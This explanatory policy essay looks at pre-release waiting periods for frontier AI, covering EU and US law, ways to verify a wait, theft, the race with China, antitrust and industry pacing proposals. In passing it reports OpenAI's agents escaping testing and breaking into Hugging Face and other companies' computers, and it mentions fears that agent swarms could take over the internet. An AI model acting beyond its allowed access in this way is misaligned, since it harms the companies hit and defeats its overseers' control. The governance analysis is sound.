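The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training. Neither American state law requires developers to give notice that early.

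The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to give the Commission a report on the model before they release it, and to go ahead only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Act does not require the developer to wait for the Commission's permission at any stage.

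Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than either state could impose.

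The power has no fixed time limit, so a restriction could last until the developer had dealt with the problem. But the Commission would have to gather evidence first, and a developer can release a model in the meantime. The law is therefore better suited to dangers that appear after release than to those people want to think about beforehand. It also applies only to the European market, so a company could respond by launching its model elsewhere.

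The Commission's power to act is less clear when the danger comes from testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. On a broad reading, this exempts accidents like the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, since a developer could argue that the model was still under development.

One reply is that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real companies' computers. This is weak, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to get out. A better reply is that the Act expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which begins under the Commission's guidelines at the start of the main training run. If a company goes on to sell the model, the Commission could treat a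 failure during testing as evidence that the company had not managed the risk properly.

The Act is less clear about models that a company never sells. Its introductory text, which guides interpretation but does not impose duties, exempts models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Under the same text, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer that used a model only for AI research could cite the first passage to claim an exemption, and the Commission could cite the second to reject the claim. Until a court decides, Europe's strongest power over releases may not apply to internal deployment, where the critics of delaying public release think the danger begins.

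### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Committees could then demand the August framework and question the officials who delayed the two models, without needing the president's agreement. A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Any bill that the current Congress leaves unfinished lapses in early January.

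Legislators already have some proposals to work from. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, while OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress could also revive the Remote Access Security Act. Doing so would strengthen the legal basis for another Fable letter, but it would not give officials a standard for deciding when to send one or require them to say when it would stop applying.

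A federal law could also replace the state laws in California and New York. If Congress chose a purely voluntary scheme, officials would lose even the reports on internal use. If it required tests and gave an agency a fixed time to object, the United States would have its first real waiting period before release.

### Which powers give time to reflect

| Instrument | What triggers it | How long it can hold a model | Does it bind? | Does it cover internal deployment? |
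|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | The NSA's director designates a model, and its developer takes part | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No | Not under the order; unclear under the framework |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department sees a national security risk | No set limit; 18 days for Fable 5 | Yes, though lawyers dispute the authority | Only use by foreign staff |
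| Government request | Officials are worried | As long as the developer agrees; 13 days from preview to public release for GPT-5.6 | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | A developer releases a new frontier model | No wait | Yes, on publication and on following its own framework | Through reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | No wait | Yes, on publication and reporting | Through reports |
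| EU AI Act | A model has systemic risk | No required wait; the Commission can restrict or withdraw it without a set limit | Yes | Disputed |

The June order comes closest to providing time for reflection, because it sets aside a period before anyone outside the developer and the government has the model. But the developer can decline to take part, and officials mainly check whether the model is dangerous, using their own secret tests. Neither the developer nor the officials have to ask other people whether they want the model released.

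The export-control letter can force a company to stop, but in June officials used it only after the release, and the company spent the time fixing one fault under pressure to get its product back. The GPT-5.6 request came earlier and seems to have led to more changes, but it worked only because OpenAI agreed to it.

The state laws mostly require paperwork, but a regulator that receives regular reports on internal use may learn of a dangerous model months before the public does. California could create a waiting period by requiring companies to publish, 30 days in advance, the report that they can now publish on the day of a release. Outsiders would then have a month to read it and object, but the company could ignore them unless the law also gave someone the power to extend the wait.

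## Verification, and rivals outside the rule

If California required developers to publish their reports 30 days before a release, officials would still need to know which version of the model a report described, whether giving 200 partner organisations access counted as a release, and how the company's own staff used the model during the wait. They would also have no power over a Chinese developer that published an equally capable model before the 30 days ended.

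### When the clock starts and stops

Developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so they can largely choose when a waiting period that starts at "the end of training" begins. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic promised to keep any new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" out of research on more capable models for 14 days after training ends. This promise has the same weakness, because Anthropic itself decides when training has ended. It also decides which models advance the frontier.

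A regulator could start the waiting period at an event that leaves a record. The developer might choose one version of the model and deposit its cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if anyone alters a single parameter. The wait would run from the day of the deposit, and an inspector could later check that the developer had released the same version.

Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because the developer could not fix problems that testers found during the wait. The rule would have to allow small changes, such as retraining that raises the model's scores on a fixed set of capability tests by less than 5%. It would also have to compare each update with the last reviewed version. Otherwise ten updates that each raised a score by 4% would raise it by 48% in total without restarting the wait.

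The interval before release could also start earlier. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the November announcement (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. Both moments are easier to date than the end of training, since computers log when a training job begins and when an employee first opens a model. An agent that never stops learning is a harder case because it has no final version to hold back. A regulator could freeze and test a copy every month, but that would be a regular inspection rather than an interval.

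It can be just as unclear when the wait ends. If each of Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members had let 500 employees use Mythos, 100,000 people would have had access to a model that Anthropic had not released. The pause Anthropic announced in November could allow similar access. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the "general release" of new frontier models, and a company can do that while still supplying partners.

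A rule could count people instead of organisations. It might allow only testers for the first 30 days, then up to 1,000 named users for a stated purpose, then everyone. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could tell whether it had exceeded it.

### What outsiders can see

A regulator could learn how a company's staff use an unreleased model only from the company's records, its use of computing power, or people working inside it.

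Access logs can record which accounts used which version of a model, when, and for what kind of job. An inspector can check a random sample of the entries. If a company ran 10,000 research jobs during a wait and 1% of them broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. But the company keeps the logs, and if it left out the forbidden jobs, an inspector would not find them even by reading every entry.

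Computing power offers a partial check on the logs. Chips draw electricity, and a developer often rents them from another company that bills for their use. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, so someone with the bills and meter readings would probably notice it. Internal use would be much harder to notice, because the same chips can serve customers one hour and run staff experiments the next. Still, if the bills total a million chip-hours and the logs account for 800,000, the company has to explain the rest.

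Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in mid-2026 that verifying a slowdown would be harder than verifying a traditional arms treaty, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* Rosenbacke and colleagues take encouragement from a 1987 treaty that allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit each other's missile sites. But those inspectors had large objects to count, while a model is a set of files, and a forbidden use of it may look much like a permitted one.

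People working inside a company can ask what a job was for, which is why *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*". It proposes giving outside groups continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

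### The evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic gave this kind of access to six METR staff members in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

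OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

When an evaluator checks whether a company has waited as agreed, delays in reporting matter more than redactions. An evaluator could confirm that a company had kept a model away from its research teams until 14 March without revealing anything about how the model works. But if a company breaks a 30-day wait and the evaluator's report appears on the fortieth day, officials learn of the breach after the launch. A better agreement would let evaluators tell a regulator at once and publish the details later.

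Six METR evaluators also cannot watch a whole company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count of 5,567 Anthropic employees on LinkedIn in July, or about 930 for each evaluator. The evaluators will have to search records, probably with AI's help, and depend on staff to tell them where to look.

Evaluators would also have to make difficult judgements. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. A safety researcher might use it to write a faster program for monitoring training runs, and the same program might let the company train its next model more cheaply. The log would list this as a safety project. An evaluator who knew the team might see that it was also capability research, but two honest evaluators could disagree.

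Evaluators could do little about even a clear violation because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Amodei's proposed law would give government or licensed testers the power to block both releases and internal training.

### Stolen and copied models

A finished model is worth stealing, and a longer wait before release gives thieves more time to take it while the public has nothing comparable. If the chance of theft were 2% a month, it would be about 11% over a six-month wait. A closed model can still be stolen after release, since its weights remain secret, but theft before release is worse in one respect, because the thief has a tool that most defenders have never used.

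The obvious remedy is to secure the model before the wait begins. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, partly to better protect its weights. Parekh reports that the company has put its most sensitive models on restricted groups of computers, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number reflects both the company's effort and how many problems its systems had.

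An interval before release does, however, delay distillation, because rivals cannot copy a model by collecting its answers until they can use it. A large partner programme weakens this protection, since any partner's account could leak answers. In the summer of 2026, as Willison records on his weblog, Anthropic called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" while responding to an open letter in support of open-weight models, which it had not signed.

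### How long a lead over China would last

Amodei estimated in November that the American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The second figure is an upper limit, so the usual lead could be shorter. He favours tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a narrow lead strengthens his case for them.

The length of a lead also depends on the capability. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. In finding software flaws, the lead was under three months, if 360 was right that its tool matched Mythos.

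Suppose an American developer waits before releasing a model and a Chinese developer releases a comparable one as soon as it can.

| Chinese developer finishes | American public lead after a 30-day wait | After a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months later | 11 months | 6 months |
| 6 months later | 5 months | None |
| 3 months later | 2 months | The Chinese model appears 3 months earlier |

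In every row, the lead is long enough to allow a 30-day wait, while a six-month wait uses up at least half of it. These figures cover only models the public can use. If the American company continues its research during the wait, its internal lead stays the same, but the gap between its internal and public models widens, as critics of delay fear.

The table also assumes that the Chinese developer works independently. If it relies on distilling the American model, it cannot begin until that model is available, and a six-month wait delays both developers by up to six months.

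Waits that restrict research add up in a different way, because each new model brings another one. If a new model makes research r times as fast, keeping it out of research for w days delays the following model by

w × (1 − 1/r)

since staff continue to work at the old speed in the meantime. With r at 1.5, Anthropic's 14 days cost less than five. Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would then slow the company by only 28 days in total.

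Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days for each model. Over six generations, the delay would total about four to six months. A wait long enough to slow self-improvement noticeably could therefore use up much of the lead over China, unless Chinese developers waited as well. If r were 3, the delay would double. Amodei has described the 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow.

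### Whether rivals may agree to wait

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to sell less or later. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would wait longer for a better product, and each company would avoid competition from the other's new model during that time.

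A safety motive might not protect companies that agree on release dates from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work. An agreement to use the same safety tests would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on dates, because each company could still launch as soon as its model passed.

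Developers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI also expected antitrust problems. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Altman is right about anything a company does alone, such as inviting evaluators or postponing its own launch, but Amodei's concern applies when a company will wait only if its rivals promise to do the same.

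On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI asked developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Their request does not exempt the companies from federal competition law. Congress could exempt them, or it could impose the same wait on every company so that they would not need to agree on one.

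### Money already committed

Anthropic's computing contracts, estimated at up to $517 billion, make waiting expensive. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $1 billion a week, or some $26 billion during a six-month wait. Delaying one model would cost the company the extra revenue that model would have brought in, rather than the full $26 billion, since its existing models would still earn money and the chips could serve customers or run safety research.

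Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. But in the stock market's first test of this view, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced the delay to its next model, eleven days after going public. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported the rise alongside growing criticism of the company from people who work on AI safety.

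One morning's trading is weak evidence, because investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, or that the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay would hurt other developers more. Still, the trading gives some reason to doubt that shareholders will punish every delay. A wait of unknown length would be harder for them to accept, because a company cannot plan its spending around it. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety.

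### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies tried to get the whole industry to slow down. Most of their proposals concern the speed of development rather than the time before release, but they face the same obstacles, and some include waiting periods.

In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code and argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*.

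The employees' statement followed on 28 July. Its signatories warned that companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

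By the end of that day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The named signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had soon signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. The blogger thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

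Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the employees were not simply rebelling against their employers, and the wording had to be mild enough for the companies to support.

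Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the statement was too mild. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean a few escaped models, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. He also doubted that better security or oversight would help much once AI was improving itself. Defenders of the statement could answer that the tools it asks for would be needed under either view. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, suggested starting with more openness about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress inside American companies.

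### Amodei's September plan and the replies

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

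Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that the public needed time to deliberate about how to use the technology. He argued for acting immediately because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

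Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order.

For the last step he described a ladder of agreements, from the easiest to the hardest:

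- Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- They test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
- They set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The middle rung is the closest to an interval before release. It is fairly easy to verify, because a standards body could see whether a model had passed its tests before a public launch. The speed limit would require each side to know what the other was doing inside its data centres. Amodei compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. But he thought the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

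Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to let them in. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. He wanted companies to get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question them, without slowing down.

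President Trump also opposed the appeal. His administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and Parekh recounts that Washington called the appeal a hoax. On 29 September Trump instead presided over the signing of the voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was also considering whether to make the accord legally binding, but the audits it calls for would not require anyone to wait.

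Critics accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic's position, and parts of his programme do favour it. A shared speed limit would tend to preserve companies' current ranking, and controls on chips and distillation would fall mainly on rivals. Musk, a supporter, also had a financial interest, since Anthropic rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from him, as Berkowitz noted. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and a fairer test is whether its author accepts burdens before rivals do.

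### What developers have done since

Anthropic has taken some steps that count under that test. Besides the 14-day wait and the postponed training run, it paused general releases until its filters against misuse improved. It also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the delay to training was meant to achieve a higher standard of safety and was not prompted by any particular security incident or concern (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice if rivals are only a few months behind.

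Amodei (2026) announced these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also outlined a law that would make some of them compulsory for every frontier developer. He still opposed a complete pause. He welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn of an accident quickly, but it would not let either one check what the other country's developers are training.

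None of these measures commits two developers to wait together. Anthropic and OpenAI each admitted evaluators and delayed models on terms that each set for itself and can change. The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier, because METR now has staff inside both companies and, if both allowed it, could report to each whether the other was keeping its promise.

### Which difficulties would defeat an interval

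A waiting period meant to keep a dangerous ability from attackers would fail if a developer outside the rule released an equally capable open-weight model. Attackers could download that model, so holding back another with the same ability would protect nobody and might deprive defenders of help. But a developer bound by the rule would still have reason to finish testing its own model for deception or hidden goals, since a rival's release does not make that model any safer.

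Hidden internal use would defeat an interval meant to stop a model from shaping its successor or to reduce the reward for finishing training first. A company could withhold a model from the public for six months while using it for research every day. Without inspectors inside the companies, such a rule would restrain mainly the honest ones. An interval meant to give outsiders time to repair their software could still work, because they need to know only the launch date.

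The other difficulties mostly limit how long a wait can last. Theft becomes more likely with each month, computing costs continue, and a lead of six to twelve months leaves room for a wait of 30 days, perhaps 90, but not for repeated waits of half a year. Unclear start and end points can shorten a wait by some days at either end, which matters much more for a 14-day wait than for a 90-day one. Competition law is an obstacle to private agreements on dates, but not to a wait that a legislature imposes on everyone.
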